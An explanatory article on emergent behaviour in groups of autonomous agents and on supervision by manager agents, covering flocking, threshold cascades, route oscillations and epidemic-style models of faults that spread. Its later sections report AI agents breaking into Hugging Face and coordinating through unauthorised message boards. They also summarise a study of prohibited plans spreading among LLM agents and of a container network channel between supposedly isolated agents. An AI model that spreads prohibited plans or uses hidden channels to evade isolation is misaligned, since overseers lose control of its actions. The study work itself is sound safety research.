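# Emergent behaviour in large groups of simple autonomous agents, and supervision by manager agents

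## Emergent behaviour and supervision in plain terms

Emergent behaviour is a pattern in a group that arises from its members' interactions and isn't written into any member's rules. Ant trails and traffic jams are examples. Engineers study it because they now build groups of robots and programs that each act on their own, and these groups sometimes produce patterns nobody wanted. One proposed safeguard is supervision, in which manager agents watch the others and correct, stop or replace those that go wrong. How much this helps depends on the problem, because a supervisor that is good at repairing broken members may be useless for stopping harm that arises while every member works exactly as specified.

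### Agents and swarms

An agent is a program or robot that senses its surroundings and acts on its own within a task. Computer scientists never settled on one definition. *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser) compared about ten and proposed a broad one, in which an agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later. The last condition excludes a payroll program, whose output does not normally change what it reads next, but includes a thermostat, because the heat it switches on changes the temperature it measures. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) gave a stricter definition that also requires agents to communicate with one another and take the initiative towards goals. The broad definition is usually enough for questions about groups, because even agents as simple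 as thermostats can interfere with each other.

A swarm is a large group of agents that act mostly on local information, and a member is one agent in such a group. In *Swarm Robotics*, Şahin (2005) listed criteria for robot swarms. The robots should be autonomous, numerous, of few different types, limited to local sensing and communication, and poor at the task when alone. He offered these criteria as yardsticks and was flexible about group size; he thought most people would accept 10 to 20 robots as a swarm.

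Şahin considered a robot simple relative to its task if it could not do the task alone or would do it badly. He put no limit on how complex its hardware or software may be. A "simple" agent is therefore one with limited information and a narrow assignment, however complex it is internally.

### Flocking without a leader

The standard example comes from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting every bird's path. He gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules in order of priority:

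1. avoid collisions with nearby flockmates;
2. try to match their velocity, meaning both heading and speed;
3. try to stay close to them.

"Nearby" means within a sphere around the boid, and a neighbour's influence falls off steeply with distance. At each moment every rule produces a request to accelerate in some direction. The program grants the requests in order of priority until it has used up the boid's maximum acceleration, so a boid on the point of a collision ignores the third rule for a while. (An early version averaged the requests instead. Opposite requests then cancelled out, and a boid could fly straight on into an obstacle.)

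Boids released near one another gather into a flock, settle on roughly the same heading and speed, and turn together. The flock splits to pass an obstacle. No boid leads, and no rule describes the flock's shape or course.

Reynolds also found that flocking depended on each boid having a limited view of the flock. In an earlier version, every boid steered towards the centre of the entire flock, and the members of a widely scattered flock all converged on that point at once. He noted too that a flock cannot split in models where everyone follows a designated leader. Both observations bear on supervision, because a supervisor typically adds a global view and a chain of command, and either can spoil a pattern that local rules produce well.

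Reynolds's flock is emergent under two working definitions. Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos (2005) reported in *Self-organization in multi-agent systems* that no commonly accepted definition existed, and described a practical test in which a function of the system is emergent if the code does not depend on any knowledge of that function. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) uses a similar definition, under which neither the individual robots' programs nor a central controller specifies the behaviour. Neither definition requires the pattern to be useful, and Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues state that emergent behaviour can be desirable or undesirable.

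A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, makes an LLM agent's decisions. Such an agent is very complex inside, but it can still act as a boid if its designer gives it a small view and a small job. Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025) tried something close to this in *LLM-Powered Swarms*. They replaced each of the three flocking rules with a written prompt and ran 3 boids for 5 steps in 30 trials, which took 1,350 prompts. The language-model version was worse than ordinary code at keeping the boids together and properly spaced, and it took about 1,054 seconds, compared with 3.5 for the code. Three boids over five steps is a very small test of flocking, and the researchers caution that each LLM agent carried out one rule and was not itself a boid. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025) comes nearer to a real swarm because its test environment treats each LLM agent as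 an individual member and restricts it to a local view and minimal local messages.

Many groups of LLM agents are less local than that because they have a shared store that all members can read and write, such as a message board, a code library or a cache. The chemical trails that one ant lays and others follow are a physical counterpart. A shared store lets members coordinate without interacting directly, but it also lets one member's mistake reach all the others.

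### What the designer wants and what each member gets

Reynolds enjoyed being surprised by his boids, at least until deadlines approached. The designer of a warehouse or a power grid wants a specific result from the whole system but gives instructions to its parts. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) attributes unwanted emergence to this mismatch.

The global specification *F* is everything the designer wants of the whole system. A single agent with partial information usually cannot act on *F* directly, so the designer writes local specifications *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, one per agent, as rewards, rules or permitted observations. These approximate *F*, and a programmer or a training process then produces behaviour that approximates them, satisfying each one most of the time. Altmann and colleagues use "emergence" only for cases in which the group satisfies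 all the local specifications but still violates *F*. This is narrower than the usual sense because it excludes every pattern the designer welcomes.

In their clearest example, two rooms are joined by one doorway, and each room holds an agent whose target is in the other room. An agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching its target. The designer wants both agents to arrive quickly. But the researchers planned or trained each agent separately, with no information about the other, and placed the two at equal distances from the doorway. Each agent follows its own rule and takes the shortest path, so both reach the doorway at the same moment and block each other until the run ends at its 30-step limit.

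In a second, milder case, two agents collect coins, and the slower one trails behind the faster one, repeatedly heading for coins that the faster one takes first. This wasted effort appeared in 15 of 20 random layouts, both for agents that planned their routes and for agents that learned them.

Changing the specifications fixed these problems. For the doorway, the researchers gave the learning agents an extra target that forced one of them into a detour, after which both finished in 13 steps on average. They changed the planning agents' map of travel costs, and those agents then got through in about 17 steps. Replacing either agent with a fresh copy would not have helped, because the copy would have walked to the same door at the same time. The evidence is limited, since the tests used two agents on toy grids and the people who devised the remedies already knew what the failure was. For the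 learning agents at the doorway, training succeeded in only 6 of 10 attempts. Still, the work is a convincing demonstration that agents with no individual faults can form a system that doesn't work.

### Faulty members and interaction failures

A faulty member is an agent that doesn't meet its specification because of breakdown, error or corruption. An interaction failure is collective harm that occurs even though every member meets its specification.

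Thermostats provide an everyday example of each. Suppose the sensor in a heating thermostat sticks at 15 degrees, so the heating runs all night. Replacing the faulty thermostat fixes the problem. Now suppose a room has a working heating thermostat that switches the heater on below 22 degrees, and a working cooling thermostat that switches the air conditioner on above 20. Between 20 and 22 degrees, the heater and air conditioner run against each other until someone turns one off. Either thermostat would pass an engineer's test, and a new one with the same setting would behave the same way. Someone has to notice the waste on the electricity bill and change one of the settings.

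The two kinds are harder to tell apart in practice. Altmann and colleagues draw on an international safety standard, ISO 21448, which separates insufficient specifications from insufficient performance by a component, and they warn that a gap in the specification can look like poor performance. A manager might therefore wrongly remove the agent that never collects a coin when the fault is in the specification.

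A common-cause failure, in which several agents fail together because they share a design, training or input, falls somewhere between the two. Şahin gives redundancy as one reason for the robustness of swarms, since another individual can make up for one that is lost. This argument assumes that failures are mostly independent. If three robots each fail on one day in a hundred, independently of each other, all three fail together on one day in a million. If the failures come from a flaw that all three share, they fail together on one day in a hundred. Swarms tend to consist of near-identical members, and copies of one language model are even more alike, so the assumption of independence needs checking each time.

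### The supervision cycle

A supervisor is an agent with authority to monitor, direct, stop or replace other agents. Engineers and researchers also call it a manager, ruler, leader, overseer or inspector. Its work runs in a cycle. In an invented example of that cycle, forty robot carts carry parcels in a warehouse, and one, cart 17, has become slow.

The supervisor first observes the carts, either by collecting their own reports or by using an independent source such as a ceiling camera. The choice matters because a cart with a broken position sensor will send wrong positions that look normal.

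Next the manager compares what it has observed with how the cart should behave. The standard may be the cart's specification (a delivery every four minutes, say) or the average of the other carts. The manager stops healthy carts after a bad hour if its threshold is too strict, and lets failing carts keep running if it is too loose. Comparison with the average doesn't work in a common-cause failure, because all the carts drift together and none stands out.

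The next step is to diagnose the problem. Cart 17 may have a worn wheel, it may have been assigned the route with the wet floor, or other carts may keep blocking its aisle. All three causes look the same in the delivery figures.

The supervisor then acts in one of roughly four ways. It can correct the cart with a new instruction or setting, or stop it. It can isolate the cart by cutting it off from the other carts and from any shared store, so that its errors do not spread. Or it can replace the cart by removing it and giving its role to another agent or a fresh copy.

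Last, the supervisor checks that deliveries are back to normal. Without this check, a supervisor that mistook the wet floor for a bad wheel could keep replacing carts.

When the same cycle is applied to the blocked doorway, the supervisor observes two agents, checks each against its own rule and finds nothing wrong, so the cycle ends at the second step with the door still jammed. Aggregate monitoring tracks a measure of the whole group, such as total load or parcels delivered per hour, instead of each member's conduct. A supervisor using it can detect a jam quickly but must still find the cause. It then needs the authority to change the rules that members follow, because the authority to replace members is not enough.

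Supervision can also have several levels. A supervisor is itself an agent and can fail like any other, so a second supervisor may watch it, and a third may watch the second. If each supervisor handles ten agents, a thousand carts need 100 supervisors at the first level, ten at the second and one at the top, for a total of 111. The higher levels generally work from summaries, which keeps the load manageable but loses detail. However, when carts from two different teams block the same aisle, only a higher-level supervisor responsible for both teams can recognise the conflict. A person may or may not oversee the top supervisor.

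Real designs fall between a leaderless flock and a full hierarchy. *Facultative Swarming* (2026) describes two engineering traditions that have developed largely separately. One uses central planning, as in warehouses where a single planner routes hundreds of robots, and the other uses purely local control. The paper also describes SoNS, a system between the two, in which robots elect temporary "brain" robots to supervise sensing, movement and decisions across part of the swarm. NASA's concept for a spacecraft swarm has a more permanent chain of command, with "rulers" over the working craft. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues call a group weakly self-organising if it reorganises itself under an internal central authority, and strongly self-organising if it does so without central control of any kind.

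### What different kinds of evidence can show

Claims about such systems rest on different kinds of support. A theoretical result shows what must follow, or what can happen, if certain assumptions hold. It can prove that a group of sensible rules leads to a bad outcome, or that no supervisor with a given view of the system could detect that outcome, but it doesn't establish how often the assumptions hold for real machines. A design study records what engineers intended and whether the parts fit together on paper. The system's reliability remains unmeasured until somebody builds it and deliberately makes it fail.

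Experiments are the best source of evidence on cause and effect, because researchers can run the same group with and without a supervisor, or with and without a planted fault, and compare the results. But those results may not hold in other settings. *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2024) points out that emergent behaviours found in simulation are difficult to reproduce on physical robots, so a result from a simulated swarm needs to be tested again even on a real swarm of the same design.

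A case study follows one large system through a long piece of real work, and can reveal problems that don't have time to appear in short experiments. There is usually only one run, with nothing to compare it to, and the people reporting on the system often built it. Incidents, such as the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing, show that a kind of failure can happen outside a planned demonstration. They give little evidence of how often it happens, because nobody counts the groups that ran without trouble. Investigators also have to reconstruct the cause from whatever logs survive.

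## How reasonable individual rules produce collective harm in theory

The jammed doorway involved only two agents and a wall with one gap. Larger groups can fail in more ways even when no member is faulty, and theorists described several of these failures decades before anyone ran large groups of LLM agents. The models below isolate the step at which sensible individual behaviour leads to collective harm, which is also the step a supervisor would have to change.

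### Costs that fall on others

Suppose 100 agents share a resource, such as a network link. Each use gives the user 1 point and takes 5 points from the group, split equally among all 100 agents. The user's own share of the loss is 5 ÷ 100 = 0.05 points, so it gains 0.95 points overall. The other 99 agents lose 4.95 points between them, but the user doesn't consider that loss when deciding.

If *k* agents use the resource, every agent loses 0.05*k* points and each user also gains 1 point. An agent is therefore 0.95 points better off using the resource than abstaining, however many others use it. So all 100 use it, and each ends at 1 − 5 = −4. If they had all abstained, each would have ended at 0. If only one agent abstained, it would end at −4.95 and the others at −3.95.

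The harm is easy to miss early on. With ten users, each user is half a point ahead, and only the 90 bystanders are losing. Users stop coming out ahead when there are 20 of them. The agents' behaviour also depends on group size. In a group of four, with the same gain and the same total cost, a user would bear 1.25 of the 5 points, which is more than it gains, so it would not use the resource. In a group of six or more, it would. A designer who tests a small team and then scales it up could therefore see agents start using the resource even though their code is the same.

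*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) made the pattern famous with herders on a common pasture, each of whom acts rationally by adding one more animal. Hardin was arguing for limits on human population growth, which need much more support than this example provides. But his remedy, "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", a rule that binds everybody, does apply to agents.

Every agent in the example works as intended, raising its own score, and a fresh copy would behave the same way. Replacing one agent with another built to abstain would save the group only 4 points out of 400. The new agent would also rank last, so a manager that judges agents by their scores would probably remove it next.

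Changing the terms for everyone does work. Any charge above 0.95 per use stops the agents in the example. A charge of 4.95, equal to the damage each use does to others, is better because it makes each user bear the full damage of 5 while still allowing an occasional use worth 6. To set this charge, the supervisor has to know how much damage a use does to the whole group, which no single member's record contains.

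With learning agents, the designer can change the reward instead. Rewarding every agent according to the group's total removes the conflict, but one agent among 100 can't easily determine whether its own action changed the total. Altmann and colleagues describe methods that compare the group's reward with what it would have been had one agent acted differently. In the example, that difference is 1 − 5 = −4, so an agent trained on it has reason to abstain. Altmann and colleagues also warn that changing rewards this way may have unintended side effects.

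### Threshold cascades

In a cascade, agents act because others have acted, whereas the agents sharing the network link would have acted the same way whatever the others did. Granovetter (1978) studied such choices in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, using riots as his illustration. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person does. Granovetter assumed that people are rational, so the threshold is the point at which joining starts to look worth the risk.

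Imagine 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

Replacing the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2 raises the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51. The window still breaks, but nobody else in the square will join a lone rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and one troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

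The general calculation is short. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of the crowd that has joined by time *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the original crowd, one rioter leads to two because two people have thresholds of 1 or lower. In the altered crowd only one person does, and that person is already rioting.

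Granovetter found a similar jump when the thresholds followed a bell-shaped distribution instead of an evenly spaced sequence. He kept the average threshold at 25 and varied the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds spread. As the standard deviation rose towards about 12.2, the final number of rioters gradually increased to about six. Just past that point, the number jumped to nearly 100.

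Chance also affects the size of a riot. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city whose thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, 37 per cent of them contain nobody with threshold 0, so no one riots. Another 14 per cent or so have one person with threshold 0 but nobody with threshold 1, and stop at a single rioter. About half the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter. Granovetter's team also simulated crowds in which friends had more influence than strangers, and in most settings the most common outcome was one rioter rather than 100.

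An inspector who interviewed everyone in both squares would find 99 matching pairs of reports and one pair that differed by a single point. No single report would be enough to tell which square was about to riot. The inspector could work it out from the full list of thresholds, but only by also knowing how people react to one another. A supervisor that checks members one at a time has the same difficulty, because the information it needs is in how the thresholds combine.

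The model also applies beyond riots. Granovetter treats the spread of a disease or a rumour as formally identical to that of a riot, and a fault that passes from agent to agent can spread the same way. Selling could also cascade among programs that sell when enough others do, which is one reason people still study the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

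Granovetter's model assumes that people join at exactly their threshold, but real agents make mistakes. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added small random errors, at an average rate of 3 per cent, so that members sometimes joined too early, held back or dropped out. They used groups of 100 at Granovetter's tipping point, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. Without errors, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. With errors, all of them reached full participation within about 25 steps. Groups of 1,000 did so in 10 steps, while outcomes in groups of ten remained hard to predict.

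This weakens the lesson of the two squares for large swarms, because a missing link in the chain matters less if somebody will eventually join by accident. That is little help when the aim is to avoid the cascade, because the predictable outcome in those groups was that everyone joined.

Nobody in either square is faulty, but replacing a member can still help, since the altered crowd is the original with one person replaced. Swapping the person with threshold 50 for someone with threshold 51 would also have helped, by stopping the riot at 50 people. But the newcomer must have a different threshold, so an identical copy wouldn't help. The swap must also come before the cascade reaches that point, because in Granovetter's simple version nobody who has joined drops out. And the supervisor can't find the right person to replace by looking for misconduct. A wide gap between thresholds near the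 bottom of the range would be a more reliable safeguard than a gap of one, since several members would have to join by mistake at about the same time to cross it.

### Identical reactions to old information

Suppose 100 agents drive to the same place each day by one of two roads. Each wants the emptier road, so it takes the one that had less traffic the day before. If 60 took the left road yesterday and 40 took the right, all 100 will take the right road today and the left road tomorrow.

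*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) sets the travel time on each road at 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers using it. If drivers split evenly between the two roads, every trip takes 60 minutes. If they all take the same road, every trip takes 100. A driver alone on the other road would take about 21.

Leaving the crowded road is a reasonable rule for a single driver, who gets home sooner and makes the split between roads more even. It causes harm when 100 drivers follow it at once in response to a traffic figure that is already out of date.

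Drivers who reconsider at different moments can still overshoot. Scherrer and Perrig (2020), in *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures*, modelled computers that choose between two network paths using load reports that arrive late. Each computer reconsiders *r* times per unit of time on average and takes whichever path looks cheaper, but the reports are *T* units old. Traffic drains towards the emptier path, passes the halfway mark and keeps coming, because the senders are still looking at the earlier state. The load on a path peaks at a share of

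*A* = 1 − 1/(2*e*^(*rT*)).

With *r* = 0.3, the peak is 73 per cent for a delay of 2 and nearly 98 per cent for a delay of 10. Under this rule, any delay produces swings that never die out. Because *r* and *T* appear only as a product, checking twice as often raises the peak as much as doubling the delay does, though a manager might well see frequent checking as diligent.

But delay alone isn't enough, and Scherrer and Perrig stress that the outcome depends on the rule for choosing. Krall (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, found that traffic in a different model stayed stable when the delay was short enough. Showing drivers an average of recent travel times instead of a snapshot also reduced the overreaction.

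Copies of one program make the problem worse because their errors don't cancel. If 100 agents each chose between two roads by tossing a coin, each road would usually get between 40 and 60 of them. A group with mixed habits can split about as evenly, since some agents head for the empty road while others expect a rush and avoid it. But 100 copies that read the same report effectively make a single decision, and all of them act on it. This resembles a common-cause failure, although no component has broken.

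Experiments with LLM agents provide some direct evidence for this. In one run by Ezaki and colleagues, 50 copies of a model, given information only about their own recent trips, went from a 21:29 split to 29:21 and then to 2:48. Such groups averaged 96 minutes a trip. Groups of people who saw traffic reports, by contrast, stayed near balance. The researchers didn't test groups that combine different models, so it is still a guess that mixing them would help, though an older theoretical result suggests it might. *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991) describes a reward scheme that makes a nearly uniform population of agents diverse, and reports that this settles the chaotic behaviour caused by delayed information.

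No driver is faulty, and a fresh copy of any driver would switch roads with the rest. A single contrarian, built to take the road that was fuller yesterday, would have a quick trip but barely change the load. Fifty contrarians among the 100 would end the oscillation, because half the group would take each road every day. But a supervisor that checked every driver against the rule "take the emptier road" would report all fifty as faulty, and replacing them with drivers that follow the rule would bring the oscillation back.

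Scherrer and Perrig examine a gentler rule in which a computer switches with a probability proportional to the difference it detects between the two paths. In their example, with a delay of 2, the loads converge smoothly when that probability is multiplied by 0.1. With a multiplier of 0.5 they overshoot before settling, and with a multiplier of 1 the swings continue indefinitely.

When everyone else is cautious, a computer that switches immediately to the less busy path does better. Self-interested users therefore won't stay cautious voluntarily, so the researchers propose that network operators either ration switching or charge for it. With a 60:40 split, their rationing rule would let at most a sixth of the 60 move, which is 10, so the loads can even out without the imbalance reversing. However, a strict limit also keeps traffic on a path that has just failed, at least until the operator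 notices. A designer who controls every member can ensure caution more easily, by writing it into the program they all share.

Other remedies limit what the agents know. When jobs are spread over many servers, sending each job to the less busy of two servers picked at random can work better than sending every job to the one that looks least busy. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005) went further in *Handling emergent resource use oscillations* and proposed selectively misinforming the agents. Giving each agent more information can make the group behave worse, as it did with Reynolds's boids, which all rushed to one point when each could see the whole flock.

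### Is emergence more than surprise?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object to the word "emergent", because each of these failures follows from a few lines of arithmetic. On this view, "emergent" only means that nobody has analysed the result yet, so the word no longer applies once somebody has.

Under some definitions, nothing in this section counts as emergent. Altmann and colleagues quote one from philosophy that requires an emergent property to be neither predictable from the simpler parts nor reducible to them. They also cite a four-level classification in which emergence at the two lower levels is predictable in principle. They place the emergence they study on the third level, partly because it is not predictable. That fits awkwardly with their doorway example, where anyone with the floor plan could foresee the jam.

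"Emergent" can mean that a behaviour surprises the system's designer or that it is absent from the system's individual parts. Study can remove the surprise, but it doesn't change what the parts contain. Granovetter's riot of 100 people surprises nobody who has worked through the sequence, yet no individual in the crowd has a disposition that amounts to "100 people riot". The definition that Altmann and colleagues use, in which every member passes and the group fails, fits the second meaning because it doesn't mention anybody's expectations.

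The sceptic can fairly reply that a property missing from every part isn't necessarily emergent. A pile of bricks can weigh a tonne although no single brick does, and nobody calls that weight emergent. The riot differs because it depends on interaction. The same 100 thresholds can produce a large riot or a tiny one depending on who pays attention to whom, while rearranging the bricks doesn't change the weight of the pile.

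By this test, the shared resource is the weakest case. Each use does the group 4 points of net harm whatever the others do, so an auditor who counted the effects on everyone could find the harm in a single act. On the two roads, the same auditor would find that one driver's switch to the emptier road helps the group when nobody else switches. In the square, replacing one person can change the number of rioters by anything from one to the entire crowd, depending on who else is there.

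The distinction between surprise and absence from the parts matters for supervision because the two call for different measures. Analysis or simulation before launch can prevent much of the surprise, so a designer who skipped it can't excuse the outcome by calling it emergent. Some surprise remains because someone who knows every threshold in a city still can't say whether the next random crowd will contain an instigator. Even a perfect analysis won't make the group's behaviour visible in any single member, so a supervisor still needs aggregate monitoring and a model of how the members affect one another.

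## What monitoring and replacement can achieve in theory

A supervisor can correct only what it notices and has the power to change. Some short calculations show how much a hierarchy can notice and change. The numbers are illustrative unless a source is named.

### How much of a group the hierarchy sees

In the warehouse example, 111 supervisors on three levels oversee a thousand workers in groups of ten. Every worker has a direct supervisor, but few pairs of workers have the same one. A thousand workers form 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs. Each group contains 45 pairs, so the 100 groups contain 4,500, or about 0.9 per cent of the total. For sets of three workers, the share is about 0.007 per cent.

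Each supervisor on the second level covers 100 workers, which raises the share of pairs with a common supervisor to about 10 per cent. The other 90 per cent share only the top supervisor, which works from summaries of summaries. Adding enough supervisors to watch every pair isn't practical either, because if each could follow 45 pairs, the warehouse would need 11,100 of them, about eleven for every worker.

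The hierarchy is probably better than these figures suggest, because most pairs of workers never affect each other. If the designer groups carts by aisle, managers may catch most of the conflicts that matter while watching 0.9 per cent of the pairs. But this requires interactions to be local and known to the designer in advance. Any member can affect any other through a network link or a shared store.

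The number of agents a supervisor must watch also depends on what it is looking for. *Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents* (Kaminka and Bowling, 2001) studies disagreement, in which team members follow different plans when they should be following the same one. In one example, two simulated helicopters wait on the ground while a scout flies ahead. When the scout finds the enemy, it radios the others to come forward, and lands. But one of the two waiting helicopters has a broken radio and keeps waiting.

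An observer who sees only the helicopters' movements has to infer their plans. If each helicopter has two possible plans, two helicopters have four possible combinations and 20 have more than a million. Kaminka and Bowling's program tracks only the combinations in which all the agents agree, and reports a disagreement when its observations fit none of them. With 3,000 simulated agents, it took less than half a second, while an older method that kept a separate record for each agent took 400 to 650 seconds in most of the test settings. However, the faster program can't identify the agents that disagree, so a supervisor using it wouldn't know which ones to correct.

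Kaminka and Bowling also worked out who has to watch whom if the agents monitor one another. Their answer depends on "key agents", whose visible behaviour differs between two plans. The scout is one, because it flies under the waiting plan and lands under the other. They proved that a team can detect every disagreement, with no false alarms, if all the key agents for each pair of plans watch each other and every other agent watches at least one of them. (The proof also requires that each pair of plans has a key agent and that observers never rule out the true plan.)

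This requires much less monitoring than having every agent watch every other, but players in simulated robot soccer still usually couldn't do it. A player could typically see two or three key agents, and the condition held in only about 5 per cent of the reconstructed game situations. Players could compensate by announcing their plans, provided the messages arrived. A single central supervisor would have to watch all the key agents, which in the worst case means the whole team.

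### Replacing the wrong members

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 workers are faulty, and the supervisors recognise 95 per cent of faulty workers but wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound ones. On average they replace 9.5 faulty workers and 49.5 sound ones, so about 84 per cent of the workers they replace are sound. This happens because sound workers outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so even a 5 per cent error rate produces more false alarms than correct detections.

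Replacing so many good workers may not matter much. If a fresh copy has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, there will be on average about 0.6 faulty workers among the 59 replacements and about 0.5 among the workers kept, so one round of replacement cuts the number of faulty workers from 10 to about 1. Replacement is a good remedy for separate, occasional faults, provided that little is lost with each replacement. It becomes wasteful if each replaced worker takes an hour of unfinished work with it, since the supervisors then throw away nearly 50 hours of good work to remove nine or ten faults.

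As faulty workers are removed, sound workers make up a larger share of those replaced. If the supervisors run the same test again with one faulty worker left, about 98 per cent of those they replace will be sound. In an interaction failure, where no individual worker is faulty, they would still replace about 50 workers per round. The harm would continue, but the constant replacements could look like progress.

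Supervisors can reduce mistaken replacements by replacing a worker only when a second, independent test also flags it. If the second test has the same error rates as the first, they remove about 9 faulty workers and 2.5 sound ones, so only about a fifth of the replacements are mistaken. This result depends on the two tests making their errors independently.

### Supervisors with the same blind spots

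If two supervisors each miss 10 per cent of faults and their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of faults escape both. If half of each supervisor's misses instead come from a shared cause, such as a kind of fault that neither can recognise, 5 per cent of faults escape both through that cause. Coincidental misses add about 0.3 points, for a total of about 5.3 per cent.

Adding more supervisors of the same kind barely helps. A third would reduce the joint miss rate from about 5.3 to 5.0 per cent, and even a hundred more would not bring it below 5. Making the original two less alike helps far more. If only a tenth of their misses had a common cause, they would jointly miss about 1.8 per cent.

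Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) that supervisors in hierarchies of LLM agents can inherit the workers' biases or get drawn into the same feedback loops, because they are built on the same kind of model. A supervisor that shares a worker's mistaken belief will tend to approve work that relies on it. If several supervisors also align their judgements with one another, they can all fail together. Adding another level of supervision doesn't necessarily help, because it may have the same weakness.

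They propose using more varied signals, observing the system in redundant ways, and clearly separating authority among supervisors. In the warehouse, this could mean checking the carts' own reports against a ceiling camera and a count of delivered parcels. One supervisor could flag a cart, and another with different information could decide whether to replace it.

The argument is plausible, but Bisconti and colleagues offer no experiments, which would be needed to show how often supervisors catch real errors. The argument's strength also depends on the size of the overlap. A supervisor running the same model as the worker can still catch an error the worker made because it lacked information. Conversely, two models from different companies may have learned the same mistake from similar training text. A plain parcel counter probably differs more from either model than the models differ from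 each other, but it can't judge the quality of a report or a piece of code.

Bisconti and colleagues also propose a boundary, the "Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon", beyond which correcting individual agents no longer restores stability. They present it as a concept for future testing and don't calculate where it lies. A standard model of epidemics provides such a boundary for faults that spread from agent to agent.

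### Faults that spread

Suppose a harmful habit can spread from one agent to another through a single contact, unlike in a threshold cascade, where an agent acts only after enough others have. While nearly all agents are still unaffected, each affected agent converts others at a rate of *b* per hour. Supervisors replace each affected agent at a rate of *g* per hour, so an affected agent lasts 1/*g* hours on average. The number of affected agents shrinks if *g* is greater than *b* and grows if *g* is less than *b*.

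Growth slows as the unaffected agents run out. If *x* is the share of agents affected, and replacements are as easy to convert as anyone else, then

d*x*/d*t* = *bx*(1 − *x*) − *gx*.

When *b* exceeds *g*, the affected share of the group settles at 1 − *g*/*b*. With *b* = 2 and *g* = 1, half the group stays affected indefinitely, even though each affected agent lasts only an hour on average. Raising *g* to 1.5 reduces the steady share to a quarter, and at *g* = 2 the habit dies out. Near the threshold, a modest increase in the supervisors' speed can therefore eliminate a problem that would otherwise be permanent.

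With *b* = 2 and *g* = 1, a habit that starts in one agent has an even chance of dying out before it takes hold. If the supervisors can make the fresh copies resistant to the habit, it always dies out in the end, but once it takes hold at these rates, it first reaches about 80 per cent of the original agents.

A shared store changes the result because agents can then pick up the habit without meeting an affected agent. Suppose a message board contains a harmful instruction, and each unaffected agent picks it up at a rate of *s* per hour. Even if agents never convert one another, the affected share settles at *s*/(*s* + *g*). With *s* = 1 and *g* = 1, that is half the group. Replacing agents nine times as fast reduces the share to a tenth, but no finite rate reduces it to zero. Even if the supervisors replaced all 1,000 agents at once, the new ones could pick up the habit from the same board.

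To end the problem, a supervisor has to deal with the agents already affected and either delete the instruction or cut off access to the board. It therefore needs authority over the board and must know that the board exists, which is harder than it sounds.

### The epidemic account of loss of control

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) at Tencent's Zhuque Lab apply this kind of model to language-model agents in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. They wanted to explain how agents that usually behave well could end up joining one another in prohibited activity. Reports of OpenAI agents coordinating through unauthorised message boards prompted the work, but Wu and colleagues don't claim to have reconstructed those events.

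The account describes three processes. First, an agent deviates by accident, for instance by deciding to obtain restricted answers instead of solving its problem. Other agents may then receive its plan and adopt it. Finally, an affected agent may correct itself, or someone outside may quarantine or reset it. Throughout, the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, stay the same, and only the text the agent is working from changes.

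Rare deviations add up. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 per decision and 1,000 agents each make 100 independent decisions, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one deviation. What happens next depends on

*R*₀ = *λq*/*γ*,

where *λ* is the rate at which an affected agent passes its state to others, *q* is the chance that a recipient adopts it, and *γ* is the rate of recovery, including quarantine and reset. In the earlier notation, *λq* is *b* and *γ* is *g*. (With several kinds of agent, *R*₀ comes from a table of such rates for every pair of kinds.) Below 1, a single deviation leads to a limited number of affected agents, 1/(1 − *R*₀) on average including the first. That is two agents when *R*₀ is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. Above 1, a large outbreak becomes possible.

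*R*₀ doesn't depend on the chance of an initial deviation, so training agents to deviate less often makes outbreaks rarer but not smaller. Limiting their size requires restricting contact, making recipients more resistant or speeding up recovery. Replacement can help only by speeding up recovery, and only if the supervisor recognises the affected agents.

Wu and colleagues tested two parts of this account separately. In one test, they checked whether supposedly separate agents could communicate, using 14 set-ups from public code for evaluating agents. These included mini-SWE-agent, a program that runs coding agents in separate "containers". Two containers started in the standard way shared a network, and a small service in one could pass new text to the other without shared files. Disconnecting the receiving container from the network stopped this. Another tool, Harbor, blocked direct contact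 by giving each run its own network. The test involved no language model, and the researchers supplied the network address, so it shows that a channel existed but not whether agents would find it.

The other test measured whether agents adopt a bad plan they receive. In each of 20 simulated office and technical scenarios, such as paying a refund or releasing software, the agent was given one of three things: a legitimate task, a direct request to do something prohibited, or the history of another agent's work, which stopped just before a prohibited action. In the last case, its only new instruction was "Continue". A model with weakened safeguards had written the histories in advance.

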